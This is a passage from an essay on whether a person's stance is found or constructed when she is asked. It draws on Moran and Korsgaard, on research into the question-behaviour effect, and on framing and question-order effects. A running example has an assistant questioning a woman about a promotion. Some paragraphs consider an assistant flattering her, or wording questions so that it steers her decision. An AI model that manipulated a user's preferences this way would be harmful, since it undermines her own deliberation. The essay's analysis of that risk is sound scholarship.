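By then, however, the researchers had told the students that both companies had moved out of state, so the students no longer had a choice to justify. The woman with the promotion may send her application that evening, which would give her a reason to keep thinking that bedtime matters less.

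Research on how people rate the options themselves suggests that choosing can have a longer effect. In the usual experiment, people rate some items, choose between pairs of them, and then tend to rate the chosen item further above the rejected one than before. Lee and Holyoak (2024) call this effect highly robust after more than 60 years of research, and PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* (2012) reports that it can last three years. The results may be compatible, since people may go back to their old opinion of cubicles while still favouring the job they chose.

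### Experience and the limits of the view

Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely think economists' assumption that preferences already exist and the constructive view are each right some of the time. In *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), they argue that people construct preferences when something is new to them and develop stable ones through experience. They cite Fischhoff to support this distinction.

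To give people an unfamiliar choice, the researchers had 84 students listen to unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and the points earned for listening. Some students began with hard choices, in which the worse noise earned more points. Others began with easy choices, in which the two noises were the same but one earned more points. All of them then chose one noise from each of 45 pairs of new noises, and afterward rated each noise.

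The students who had started with easy choices felt surer of their preferences in the later task than those who had started with hard ones. But their choices matched their final ratings no better, and if anything less well, although the overall difference was not significant. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that the easy choices had made the trade-offs seem simpler than they were. An assistant should therefore be careful about treating a confident yes as settled, especially if its questions have made the decision look easier than it is.

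Stable preferences can also have an arbitrary starting point. Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) used the term "coherent arbitrariness" for a pattern in which people's first valuation is arbitrary but their later ones are consistent with it. Someone who always gives the same ranking might therefore have consistently given a different one if her first valuation had been different. Simon and colleagues take the 2003 work to suggest that constructed preferences tend to be confined in scope, which would limit how much one arbitrary answer could affect others.

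The constructive view applies least well where people have chosen often and lived with the results. The experienced parent in Hoeffler and Ariely's example has already pushed a heavy pushchair and knows she wants a light one. Preference reversals also eventually disappeared in experimental markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. That result fits Plott's hypothesis, though the market may have formed consistent preferences instead of revealing them.

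The view also gives little reason to doubt a stance that someone worked out earlier. The woman who talked the job over with her husband last winter may well have constructed her preference then, from whatever they happened to discuss, but she can still report it now.

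## The view that a stance formed in answering can still be one's own

If a preference the woman formed last winter can be hers today, it is hard to see why one she forms this afternoon could not be. Several philosophers think that whether she held a stance before she was asked does not determine whether it is hers. On their view, she normally answers a question about what she wants by making up her mind, and the stance is hers because she formed it.

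### Moran on making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran points out that "I don't know what I want" can mean two things. Someone may suspect that she has a desire she has been hiding from herself. Moran calls her question theoretical, and she answers it by finding out what she already wants. Someone else may say this while choosing between two options. She has no settled desire to find, so her question is deliberative and she answers it by deciding.

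Moran builds on an observation that Gareth Evans published in 1982. If you ask someone whether she thinks there will be a third world war, she thinks about the state of the world, just as she would if you had asked whether there will be one. She doesn't inspect her own mind. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because she looks through the question about her belief to the question about the world. Moran thinks something similar often holds for desires. A person asking herself "Is this what I really want?" can answer by considering what is worth wanting.

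This is odd, because the state of the world and the state of her mind are different facts. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, explains when she may answer one question by answering the other. Applied to the promotion, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To say whether she stands behind wanting the promotion, she considers whether it is worth wanting.
2. Her conclusion determines whether she stands behind it.
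3. So in reaching the conclusion she takes the stance, and she knows that she has taken it without having to observe herself.

Her husband can't use this method. Even if he is sure the promotion is worth wanting, he needs evidence about her to learn whether she wants it.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, and Moran admits that this step often fails. He calls the capacity behind it "partial, fragile, and imperfect", and in *Replies to Critics* he suggests that its failures are easier to see with attitudes other than belief. The mother in Frankfurt's example, who concluded that she should give up her child and then couldn't, is one such case. Moran regards transparency as a standard that people can fall short of, and he thinks something has gone wrong when a person's conclusions about what is desirable do not affect her desires.

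The philosopher Jane Heal objected that factors beyond our control do much to form our minds. Moran agrees that people form most of their attitudes without deliberating. He claims only that a person *can* settle what she thinks by weighing reasons, which few of his critics would deny. He also denies that she can adopt an attitude at will. The woman can't come to think the promotion worthwhile just because thinking so would be convenient.

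Moran gives the example of someone who settles a question by flipping a coin, then flips it again "to make sure". The second flip makes no sense as further evidence, since the first could settle the question only because he let it. Similarly, if the assistant reminds the woman that she stood behind the promotion, and she thinks "I said yes, so I must want it", she has stopped deliberating and is treating her own decision as evidence about what she wants.

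Corbi (2007) thinks that Moran draws the line between the theoretical and the deliberative in the wrong place, and that much of what Moran describes as an interplay between them happens within deliberation. The promotion example seems to support Corbi. If the woman notices that her stomach sinks when she pictures the empty evenings, she has observed something about herself. But she may also treat the feeling as a sign that the evenings matter more than she had recognized, and she would deliberate worse if she ignored it.

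### Putting a desire into words, and deciding to act on it

Charles Taylor came to a similar view by thinking about language. In "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), he discusses a man trying to give up rich cakes. The man may see this as a matter of health and weigh one satisfaction against others, or he may see it as a matter of dignity and regard his craving as something a better person would master. Taylor argues that the man's choice of description affects what he wants. People begin with a largely inarticulate sense of what is important, and putting it into words partly reshapes it.

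Taylor thinks a person can still get the description wrong, because her words have to be faithful to the sense of importance she started with, even though they also change it. Moran adds that merely describing a feeling in a new way doesn't change it; the person has to come to see it that way. Suppose the assistant suggests that the promotion is about finally being taken seriously. If the woman agrees out of politeness, her desire stays as it was, but if the phrase strikes her as true, she may want the job more than before, or for a different reason.

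Christine Korsgaard treats endorsement as an act in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992). A person who notices a desire can ask whether it gives her a reason to do anything, and however strong the desire is, she still has to decide. When someone deliberates, Korsgaard writes, it is as if there were "something which is you, and which chooses which desire to act on". Thomas Nagel, discussing her account in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, observes that whatever we discover about our beliefs and intentions through reflection presents us with a new decision. If the woman realises that she wants the job partly to impress her father, she has yet to decide what to do about it.

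Korsgaard recognises that the person still needs some basis for the decision. Her answer is practical identity, a description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living. For the woman, "the career you have worked for" and "the parent you want to be" point to two such descriptions, and she values herself under both. If an assistant picks one of them, it also picks the standard she will use to judge her desire.

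A later paper, Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), partly answers this difficulty. Korsgaard argues that an action has to come from the person, not from some force working on her or in her, and that good deliberation unifies her. A yes that she gave only as a professional would not unify her. But this standard is demanding for someone whose roles really do conflict, and it doesn't show how the assistant could word a question so that she can answer as a whole person.

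### A building code for preferences

Economists face a practical version of this problem when they try to price something like a polluted lake. Because nobody buys or sells the lake, they often ask people how much they would pay to clean it up, a method called contingent valuation. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, think people have strong values about such things but do not hold them as dollar amounts.

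They cite an earlier study in which people judged how serious a loss to society one death from each of 34 causes would be. One group compared each death with a loss of $1,000,000 and another with a loss of $10,000. The groups' average ratings were almost the same. The first group rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 times its sum, or $910,000, and the second at 0.89 times its sum, or $8,900. Across all the causes, the groups' averages correlated at 0.94. People seem to have had a steady sense of which deaths were worse without knowing what any of them was worth in money.

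Gregory and colleagues conclude that survey designers should see themselves as architects building "a defensible expression of value", not as archaeologists uncovering one. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, use the same comparison and propose a "building code", guidelines for avoiding faults in the construction. They argue that the code should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. An assistant trying only to predict whether the woman would apply might do best to ask about her career, if her colleagues will ask about it too, but the same question could be a poor way to help her decide.

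With no existing value to check the answer against, Gregory and colleagues judge the process that produced it. They set five conditions:

- It should cover all the dimensions of value that matter to people.
- It should give people little cause to refuse to answer.
- It should exclude considerations that are irrelevant to the decision.
- It should separate facts from values, so that nobody needs technical expertise to say what she cares about.
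- It should ask the question that the decision actually depends on.

Most of these conditions carry over to the promotion. The woman can say how much her evenings matter without knowing how many the job would take, and someone who has done the job can tell her how many. The condition about refusals is less suitable, because a survey needs answers but she should be free to say she doesn't know yet.

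Under their proposal, the people affected by a decision first list what matters. They then score each item and say how much weight it should get, while an analyst checks their answers for consistency. For instance, someone who says that A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, should agree that A matters eight times as much as C. Finally, the analyst varies the scores and weights to see how much the result depends on them.

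Suppose the woman compares the new job with her present one on three things she has named herself. On a scale of 100 points, the new job is 50 points better for the work, 30 points better for pay and 70 points worse for evenings at home. She gives pay a fifth of the total weight. If evenings get a weight of *w*, the work gets 0.8 − *w*, and the overall advantage of the new job is

*50(0.8 − w) + 30(0.2) − 70w = 46 − 120w*

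The new job comes out ahead if *w* is below about 0.38. At a weight of 0.2 it leads by 22 points, and she would have to nearly double the weight on evenings to change the result. At 0.35 it leads by only 4 points, and at 0.4 it trails by 2. If her weight were 0.35, she could see that her yes depended on a difference in weight too small for anyone to be sure of. Slight changes in emphasis could easily move her weights that far, given how the students' ratings shifted in the job experiments.

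The procedure also gives the analyst some power. When groups arrive at different totals, Gregory and colleagues suggest that the analyst go back and ask whether each group would accept small changes that bring its total closer to the others'. A group can refuse, but the analyst is asking with a result in mind. An assistant would be doing much the same if it asked the woman whether she could live with a slightly lower weight on bedtime.

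### Telling her own deliberation from steering

The main objection to this view is that if the woman makes her stance by answering, whoever words the question helps to make it. She would make up her mind just as Moran describes after either the career question or the parent question, but she would reach opposite answers. Evans's example makes this problem easy to miss because whether there will be a third world war doesn't depend on what the person asked cares about, so a badly chosen question can at worst lead them to a mistake. Whether a promotion is worth wanting may depend on what the woman cares about and how much. The view therefore needs a way to distinguish a person's own deliberation from steering.

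Moran's work suggests *responsiveness to reasons* as a test. He distinguishes committing oneself to a desire because its object seems worthwhile from merely bringing a desire about, as one might pinch oneself to produce a sensation. An assistant that flattered the woman until she felt ambitious would be bringing a desire about. But her fifteen years of work are a real reason to take the job, and bedtime is a real reason to turn it down, so her answers to the career question and the parent question both pass. A stricter test is whether her answer would change if the facts did. Her yes might well change if the salary fell. But she is responding only to the reasons she has in view, and the career question never got her thinking about childcare, so her yes might not change if her mother moved away.

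*Openness to contrary considerations* works better. After she says yes, the assistant could bring up the evenings and see whether she is willing to reconsider. If she is not, the career wording has led her to close a question she had reason to keep open. If she is, her first yes was provisional, and it becomes her considered answer only once she has taken the evenings into account. The parent question needs the same check, but there the assistant would bring up her years of work after she says no.

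Contrary considerations never run out, so the assistant might steer her again by choosing among them. That risk is smaller here because she mentioned the evenings herself, before the assistant asked her anything, so it could bring them up again without any theory of what ought to matter to her. When someone has mentioned nothing of the kind, the assistant could ask what else is at stake for them, as Gregory and colleagues would have their analysts do, though the answer will depend partly on what the conversation has been about.

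The remaining candidate is *awareness of the influence*. Moran mentions a person who may decline to believe his eyes because he has learned that he is in an experiment and that what he seems to see will be unreal. Similarly, the assistant could tell the woman that it asked about her career and might just as reasonably have asked about her children. She may say that this makes no difference, or that in that case she isn't sure. John Christman's account of autonomy includes a related condition about how a person came to have a desire. On Nagel's reading of Korsgaard, learning about the wording gives the woman something else to decide about but can't settle the matter for her.

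However, awareness of an influence is an imperfect test of whether a stance is one's own. Moran concedes that an appearance can still sway someone who knows not to trust it, and the career wording might do the same. Gregory and colleagues report that people are typically unaware of how they simplify a complicated judgement and use fewer pieces of information than they say they do. The woman might therefore sincerely deny an influence that was decisive. Awareness also seems unnecessary. If a friend's well-chosen question once led her to weigh everything that mattered to her, forgetting the question doesn't make her conclusion less her own.

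Openness is the most useful of these marks, provided that the woman actually hears the considerations rather than just being willing to hear them. But it cannot guarantee a single answer. She might hear both sides, learn about the wording, find that she is almost evenly divided and decide to apply. If the conversation had ended on the children, she might have decided to stay where she was. The conversation would then have created her yes, but Moran and Korsgaard could reasonably say that it was still her own, since she knew how close the decision was and committed herself anyway. The assistant could in good conscience help her apply, though it could not truthfully tell her that she had wanted this all along.

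## Whether being asked changes the person asked

A question can change what someone does even if her answer only reports what she already thought. The woman may have decided last winter to apply for the promotion, then put it off until the assistant's question reminded her. Researchers call any change in a person caused by measuring or questioning them *measurement reactivity*. One kind they have studied is the *question-behaviour effect*, in which answering a question about an action makes people more likely, or sometimes less likely, to do it.

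### Predictions that helped to make themselves true

In 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Of these people, 49% said they would, and 31% agreed when the request came later. Among people who had made no prediction, only 4% agreed. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing" because people overestimated their generosity and then became more generous, which made their predictions less wrong.

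Predicting an action could also make people less likely to do it. Sherman tested this with actions most people would like to think they would refuse, such as singing over the telephone. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) reports that 40% of those who made a prediction about an undesirable action went on to do it, compared with 68% of those who made none.

In Sherman's study, 49% of the people asked to predict whether they would collect money said they would, and 31% agreed to do it. Only 4% of the people who made no prediction agreed, so most of those who agreed after predicting would have refused if nobody had asked them to predict. Without that second group, Sherman might have concluded that people predict their own behavior fairly well but slightly overestimate their generosity. An assistant has no such group for comparison, because it sees only the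 users it has questioned.

In *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior*, Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) studied purchases of cars and personal computers. Asking people once how likely they were to buy made them more likely to do so. People with little intention of buying became even less likely to buy when they were asked repeatedly. Both effects were weaker in people who had experience with the product.

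In *The effect of measuring intent on brand-level purchase behavior*, Fitzsimons and Morwitz (1996) looked at how asking people about their intent to buy affected which brands they chose. The question named no brand, but car owners who answered it were more likely to buy the brand they already had, and people new to the market were more likely to buy one of the most popular brands.

### Separating the question from what follows it

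Researchers testing a treatment often question everyone beforehand to get a baseline. Rodrigues, O'Brien and French (2015), in *The question-behavior effect*, explain how this can mislead them. Questions about drinking may make people notice that they drink too much and cut down. If everyone in the trial answers them, the untreated group may improve too, and the treatment will look less effective than it is. The questions could also make people more willing to engage with the treatment, so that it looks more effective than it would be for people who had not been questioned first.

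A *Solomon four-group design* separates these effects. Researchers decide at random who answers the baseline questions and, also at random, who gets the treatment. Suppose that the treatment is a reflective conversation with an assistant, and that these invented figures are the percentages of people who apply for a promotion within a month:

| | Conversation | No conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire beforehand | 46 | 42 |
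| No questionnaire | 45 | 35 |

The questionnaire alone raises applications by 7 points (42 − 35), and the conversation alone raises them by 10 (45 − 35). But among people who filled in the questionnaire, the conversation adds only 4 points (46 − 42), perhaps because the questionnaire had already made them think. A researcher who gave everyone the questionnaire would find the 4-point effect but miss the 10-point effect of the conversation on its own.

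### How large the effect is

Several reviews have pooled the experiments and reached quite different results. Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues (*A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect*, 2016) and Wood, Conner and colleagues (*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, 2015) found the largest average effects. Wilding and colleagues included more kinds of question and found a smaller average effect. Rodrigues and colleagues counted only randomised trials about health, and Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (*Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, 2020) later added ten newer trials to that set.

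The averages below are standardised mean differences. Each is the gap between people who answered the questions and those who didn't, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.

| Review | What it covers | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 studies, published and unpublished | 0.28 | 0.24 to 0.32 |
| Wood and colleagues | 116 published tests of questions about intentions or predictions | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
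| Wilding and colleagues | 94 tests of many kinds of question | 0.14 | 0.11 to 0.18 |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 randomised health trials | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomised health trials with 104,388 people | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |

For an action that people either take or don't, a standard conversion multiplies the odds of acting by *e*^(1.81*d*), where *d* is the average effect. If 50 in 100 people would act without being asked a question, about 53 would act after being asked one if the effect is 0.06, and about 61 if it is 0.24. If only 10 in 100 would act anyway, those numbers would be about 11 and 15. By the same conversion, Sherman's 31% and 4% correspond to an effect of about 1.3, more than twenty times the average in the 2020 review.

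Some of the disagreement comes from what the reviewers counted. Wood and colleagues left out questions about past behaviour, which had an average effect of 0.07 in Wilding and colleagues' review, while questions asking for a prediction averaged 0.25. Most of the tests in Wood and colleagues' review used students, who showed larger effects than other people (0.31 versus 0.12). Effects were also larger in the laboratory than outside it (0.38 versus 0.17). Laboratory researchers nearly always measured behaviour straight after the question, and the effect fades with time.

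The estimated effect also depends on the quality of the studies. Wilding and colleagues found an average effect of 0.07 in randomised trials and 0.20 in controlled studies without randomisation. The eight tests with a Solomon design averaged 0.02, although the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.17. In seven studies that reported both figures, the effect was 0.42 among people who completed the questions and 0.08 among everyone assigned to answer them. People who fill in a form about cancer screening are probably more likely to go for screening anyway, so leaving out those who didn't fill it in exaggerates the form's effect.

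Studies that found no effect also seem to have been less likely to be published. A statistical correction for missing studies lowers Wood and colleagues' average effect to 0.15 and Wilding and colleagues' to 0.08.

The most serious challenge to the effect comes from six trials in the 2020 review that were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance. Their average effect was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, while the other 37 trials averaged 0.09. Miles and colleagues still think the effect is real, partly because it also appeared in trials with a low risk of bias (0.07), but they accept that it could be an artefact of publication bias.

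The preregistered trials may also have used a weak version of the treatment. Two of the six, which together had about three-quarters of the participants, asked people how much they would regret not acting. Wood and colleagues had already found smaller effects in studies with such questions (0.08, compared with 0.26 in the rest), and suggest that people may find them manipulative. Miles and colleagues searched for trials only up to July 2018, so their average doesn't include trials published since.

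### How a question might change behaviour

The simplest explanation is that a question brings an attitude to mind, and people then act on it. Morwitz and Fitzsimons, in *The Mere-Measurement Effect* (2004), tested this with 285 students and five Canadian candy bars not sold in the United States. The students read made-up ratings of the bars and wrote a sentence or two about why they liked or disliked one. At some point, most were also asked how likely they would be to try a Canadian candy bar if they could buy one at home. Then everyone chose a bar to keep. Students who had answered the question were more likely than the others to choose a bar if a favourable attitude to it was fresh in their minds, and less likely if the attitude was unfavourable.

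If this is how the effect works, a small average could hide larger changes in opposite directions. But when Wood and colleagues looked for signs of it across their 116 tests, they found few. Effects were slightly larger where more people had answered a question about something they probably liked, but this explained less than 0.1% of the variation and disappeared once the researchers allowed for other differences. Asking more questions, which should bring an attitude more firmly to mind, made no difference. Nor does a brief reminder easily explain why, in one trial, a questionnaire was still affecting blood donations a year later. (Four other health trials found no effect after a year.)

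Another explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own standards. A question about exercise reminds someone that she ought to exercise and hasn't been, and she can relieve the discomfort by going for a run. Here too, Wood and colleagues found no larger effects where they expected more discomfort. Wilding and colleagues describe a then unpublished study that fits this explanation better. After a questionnaire about bowel screening, 97.8% of people returned their screening kits, compared with 94.5% after an unrelated questionnaire. Among people offered £5 to complete the screening questionnaire, 94.3% returned their kits. Dissonance could explain this, because people with an outside reason for answering may feel less need to live up to their answers.

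Sherman thought that predicting an action makes people imagine doing it, and that they recall the imagined scene when they get the chance to act. This fits the finding that predictions have larger effects than statements of intention (0.29 versus 0.12). However, all the studies that asked only about intentions took place outside the laboratory, where effects are smaller anyway. Effects were also smaller where the wording should have made the action easier to picture, though they should have been larger if Sherman were right.

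None of these explanations has been ruled out, because the tests were indirect. Few of the original experiments measured what came to people's minds or how uncomfortable they felt, so Wood and colleagues had to rely on ratings of how participants had probably felt. Spangenberg and colleagues analyzed a different set of studies and found varying degrees of support for explanations based on attitudes, consistency, fluency and motivation.

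### Answers that help to confirm themselves

In 1988, Jack Feldman and John Lynch proposed an explanation closer to the constructive view of preferences. When a researcher asks people about an intention they don't have, they may form one to answer the question, and later act on it because it comes to mind. Feldman and Lynch called this *self-generated validity*, because the answer predicts behaviour that it helped to cause.

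Chandon and colleagues studied whether asking people about their intentions changes how closely their purchases follow those intentions. They compared customers of an online grocer in France, and car and computer buyers in the United States, who had answered a survey about their intentions with similar people who had not, whose intentions they estimated. In their summary on MarketingProfs, they report that the correlation between intentions and purchases was 58% greater among the people surveyed. At the grocer, a one-point increase on a five-point scale of intention was associated with €52.71 more profit per customer among those surveyed, compared with €23.95 among those not surveyed.

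Yamaguchi (山口) points out in *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生* that a flaw in a survey can look like proof of its accuracy. A pollster may check a survey by seeing whether the people who said they would vote did, but saying so may have helped get them to the polls. An assistant could make the same mistake if it took the woman's application as confirmation that her yes had been right.

But the stronger correlation doesn't show that people formed their intentions during the survey. They may have already had them and acted on them more consistently after putting them into words. If the intentions were new, we would expect questions to have larger effects on unfamiliar actions, but the evidence is mixed. Spangenberg and colleagues found this pattern, while Wood and colleagues found no reliable difference. In two studies of blood donors, questions increased donations among experienced donors but not among novices.

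### Acting on a stance and acquiring one

A question may therefore change what the woman does without changing her stance. If she decided last winter to seek the promotion, either the career question or the parent question could remind her to apply before the deadline. If the career question had instead created her decision, she might also apply, so counting applications would not distinguish the two cases.

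The study of car buyers shows that a question's effect can depend on a person's prior experience. Owners already had a brand to go back to, so the question may only have brought an existing attitude to mind. People new to the market had less to go on, and the question moved them towards the best-known brands. That looks more like forming a preference than acting on one. To show that the question also manufactured the preference, Fitzsimons and Morwitz would have needed to find that an equally fair question led similar buyers to other brands.

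A question can also manufacture an endorsement even when the question-behaviour effect is small. Suppose that 55 in 100 women with this dilemma would apply if asked nothing, 58 would apply after the career question and 52 would apply after the parent question. Each question changes behaviour by only 3 percentage points, which corresponds to an effect size of about 0.06. A study that used each wording for half of its participants would find no effect, because the changes would cancel out. Yet the share of users who endorsed the promotion could differ by 30 points between the two questions, as in the earlier example.

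## How far wording and order decide the answer

The 30-point gap is invented, but researchers have found real gaps at least that large. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine that an unusual disease was about to reach the United States and would probably kill 600 people. They had to choose between two programmes for fighting it, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths:

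| Version | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 22% |

Both groups faced the same options, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. By the same arithmetic as for the career and parent questions, at least 50 of every 72 people who chose the certain programme in the first group would have chosen the gamble in the second.

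In 2014 the Many Labs project, a collaboration that repeated classic experiments, ran the disease problem in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people. The effect was about half the original size, at roughly 0.6 standard deviations. With an effect that size, roughly 63% would choose the certain programme in one version and 37% in the other, so the majority choice still reverses.

The psychologist David Mandel objects that the two versions may not mean the same thing. Readers could take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, which would make the certain programme better than one that saves exactly 200. When he wrote "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the effect disappeared, though other researchers have found it after removing the ambiguity. If Mandel is right, some people who seemed to contradict each other were answering different questions.

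Changing a single verb in a survey question produced a similar gap. In a 1974 survey, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one random half of a national sample whether the United States should *forbid* public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should *allow* them. About 28% of the first half wanted to forbid the speeches, but about 44% of the second half would not allow them. Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, so the answers of around 16 people in 100 seem to have depended on the verb. One explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" sounds like approval, so people with mixed feelings don't want to say yes to either.

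### Opinions about a law that did not exist

In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues asked people around Cincinnati whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. There was no such act, so nobody could have had a stance on it, but about a third of the respondents gave an opinion. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion on the matter, about a tenth or fewer gave one.

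The people who gave these answers clearly formed an opinion when asked, but their answers need not be random. Schuman and Presser got similar results with real bills that hardly anyone had heard of, and thought that respondents guessed what a bill did from its name and then judged it on that guess. Someone who distrusts the government may say no to any act with "public affairs" in the title, however the interviewer words the question. Her distrust is real and may be long-standing, but it would be a mistake to record it as a view about the act.

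The woman with the promotion knows far more about her own life than these respondents knew about the act. But an assistant that asks her "Do you stand behind this?" hasn't first asked whether she has a view, and asking that first removed most of the opinions in Cincinnati.

### What an earlier question does to a later one

Schuman and Presser also changed the order of questions. In 1980, they asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to send home the news as they saw it. About 55% said yes when this question came first, and about 75% said yes when it followed a question about whether Communist countries should let in American reporters. The earlier question seems to have made people think about fairness between the two sides. It is hard to call that a distortion, since many of those who said no would presumably have accepted fairness as relevant if anyone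 had brought it up.

Sometimes the earlier question does not supply a reason of this kind. In a 1997 Gallup poll, interviewers asked half the respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then asked the same about Al Gore, his vice-president. They asked the other half about Gore first. When each man came first, 50% trusted Clinton and 68% trusted Gore. When each came second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3. Moore (2002), in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, analysed this poll and three others. In one of them, about the Republicans Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, the gap was wider when each man came second. An assistant could not easily have predicted whether the order would narrow or widen the gap.

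There is a regularity underneath, however. Leaving out people who had no opinion, the answers about Clinton and Gore were:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Trusted Clinton only | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Trusted Gore only | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Trusted neither | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Trusted exactly one of them | about 22% | about 22% |

The order changed how many people trusted each man but hardly changed how many trusted exactly one of them. Wang and Busemeyer (2013) predicted this pattern, which they call the *QQ equality* (for "quantum question"), from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. The model represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length 1. Answering yes to a question keeps only the part of the arrow that points in the "yes" directions, and the squared length of that part is the probability of answering yes. The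 model then applies the second question to the part that remains.

Let *A* be the operation of keeping the "yes" part for Clinton, and *B* the same for Gore. The operations for "no" are 1 − *A* and 1 − *B*. Performing an operation twice does no more than performing it once, so *AA* = *A*. If the Clinton question comes first, the probability of giving the same answer to both questions depends on

*ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA*

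Swapping *A* and *B* leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the share of people who give matching answers must be the same in both orders. The order can still change how many people say yes to each question, because *AB* and *BA* can be different operations.

Wang and her colleagues (2014) tested the prediction in 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and in two laboratory experiments, and found strong support for it. According to Inside Science, the equality failed, as the researchers expected, in a survey where a third question came between the two. Wang does not claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

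On this model, answering the first question turns an indefinite state into a definite one, which is close to the view that people construct their answers. The data don't require that conclusion. Researchers with a rival model, in which people reason by ordinary probability theory but with random noise, also claim to explain the equality. The table would also fit a simpler description, in which about 7 people in 100, on balance, trusted both men when asked about Gore first and neither when asked about Clinton first, and everyone else could have had a settled opinion.

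The regularity makes it likely that a person's earlier answers in a sequence affect the later ones. If the woman said yes to the career question, she might find it easier to say yes again, or she might feel she owed it to the children to say no to the next question.

### Whether conviction or careful thought protects people

In 1988, Jon Krosnick and Schuman tested whether wording and order affect only people who don't care much about the subject. They used a series of survey experiments in which respondents had also said how intensely they felt, how important the issue was to them, or how certain they were. People with strong attitudes by these measures were generally as susceptible as everyone else. The clearest exception was that people with weaker feelings were more likely to switch to a middle option when a question offered one.

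Krosnick and Schuman's result means we cannot identify people with settled stances by asking how sure they are. Confidence was a poor guide in Hoeffler and Ariely's noise experiment too.

Thinking harder does not seem to make people much less susceptible to framing. In "Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames" (2003), Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir gave people framing problems and asked some of them to justify their choices. They also measured *need for cognition*, how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Neither the request for reasons nor a high score made people less likely to follow the frame they saw. But when people saw both versions of a problem, those who enjoyed thinking gave more consistent answers. They were apparently good at noticing when two frames conflicted, which doesn't help someone who sees only one.

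In a 2015 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers moral dilemmas in different orders, along with differently worded versions of the disease problem. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it. People tend to judge the two cases more alike if they read about the push first. The philosophers showed order and framing effects about as large as those of other academics. So did specialists in ethics, and philosophers who said they already knew the dilemmas and had a stable opinion about them. Telling people to take their time and consider how they would respond to a differently worded case did not remove the effects.

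These philosophers had presumably done much of the reflecting that the woman's assistant is trying to prompt. People may know their own minds better about a job than about trolley cases, which are remote from anything they will ever have to do, but the experiments give us no reason to assume this.

### Showing people that their answers conflict

People who see both frames can at least notice the conflict, so the natural next step is to show them their inconsistent answers and ask which they want to keep. In 1984, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people with conflicting answers to the disease problem were typically puzzled. Even after rereading both versions, they still wanted the certain programme when they thought about lives saved and the gamble when they thought about deaths, but they also wanted to be consistent.

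Most of the systematic research uses gambles, partly because of something that happened to the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave him two choices like these, in which a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
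| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, risky | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the risky option in the second. But within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same under either option, so according to Savage's *sure-thing principle* they should not affect the decision. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical, so a person should take the safe option in both or the risky option in both. Savage himself broke the principle at first, then thought it over, changed his answer and concluded that he had corrected an error.

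Dietrich, Staras and Sugden argue in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage's reasoning was sound in form but does not support claims about people's latent preferences. He reasoned his way to a preference that fitted his principle. He could have done this whether or not he already had that preference, so his reasoning doesn't show that he discovered what he preferred all along.

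In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices, then gave each person a written argument against what they had chosen. Those who had broken the principle read Savage's argument, and those who had kept to it read Allais's. Unlike Savage, most of them did not change their minds, and breaking the principle remained the most common response.

The sample was small and the money imaginary, so economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments:

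| First choices | Argument they read | Later kept to the principle | Later broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the principle (87 people) | Against it | 54 | 33 |
| Broke the principle (60 people) | For it | 32 | 28 |

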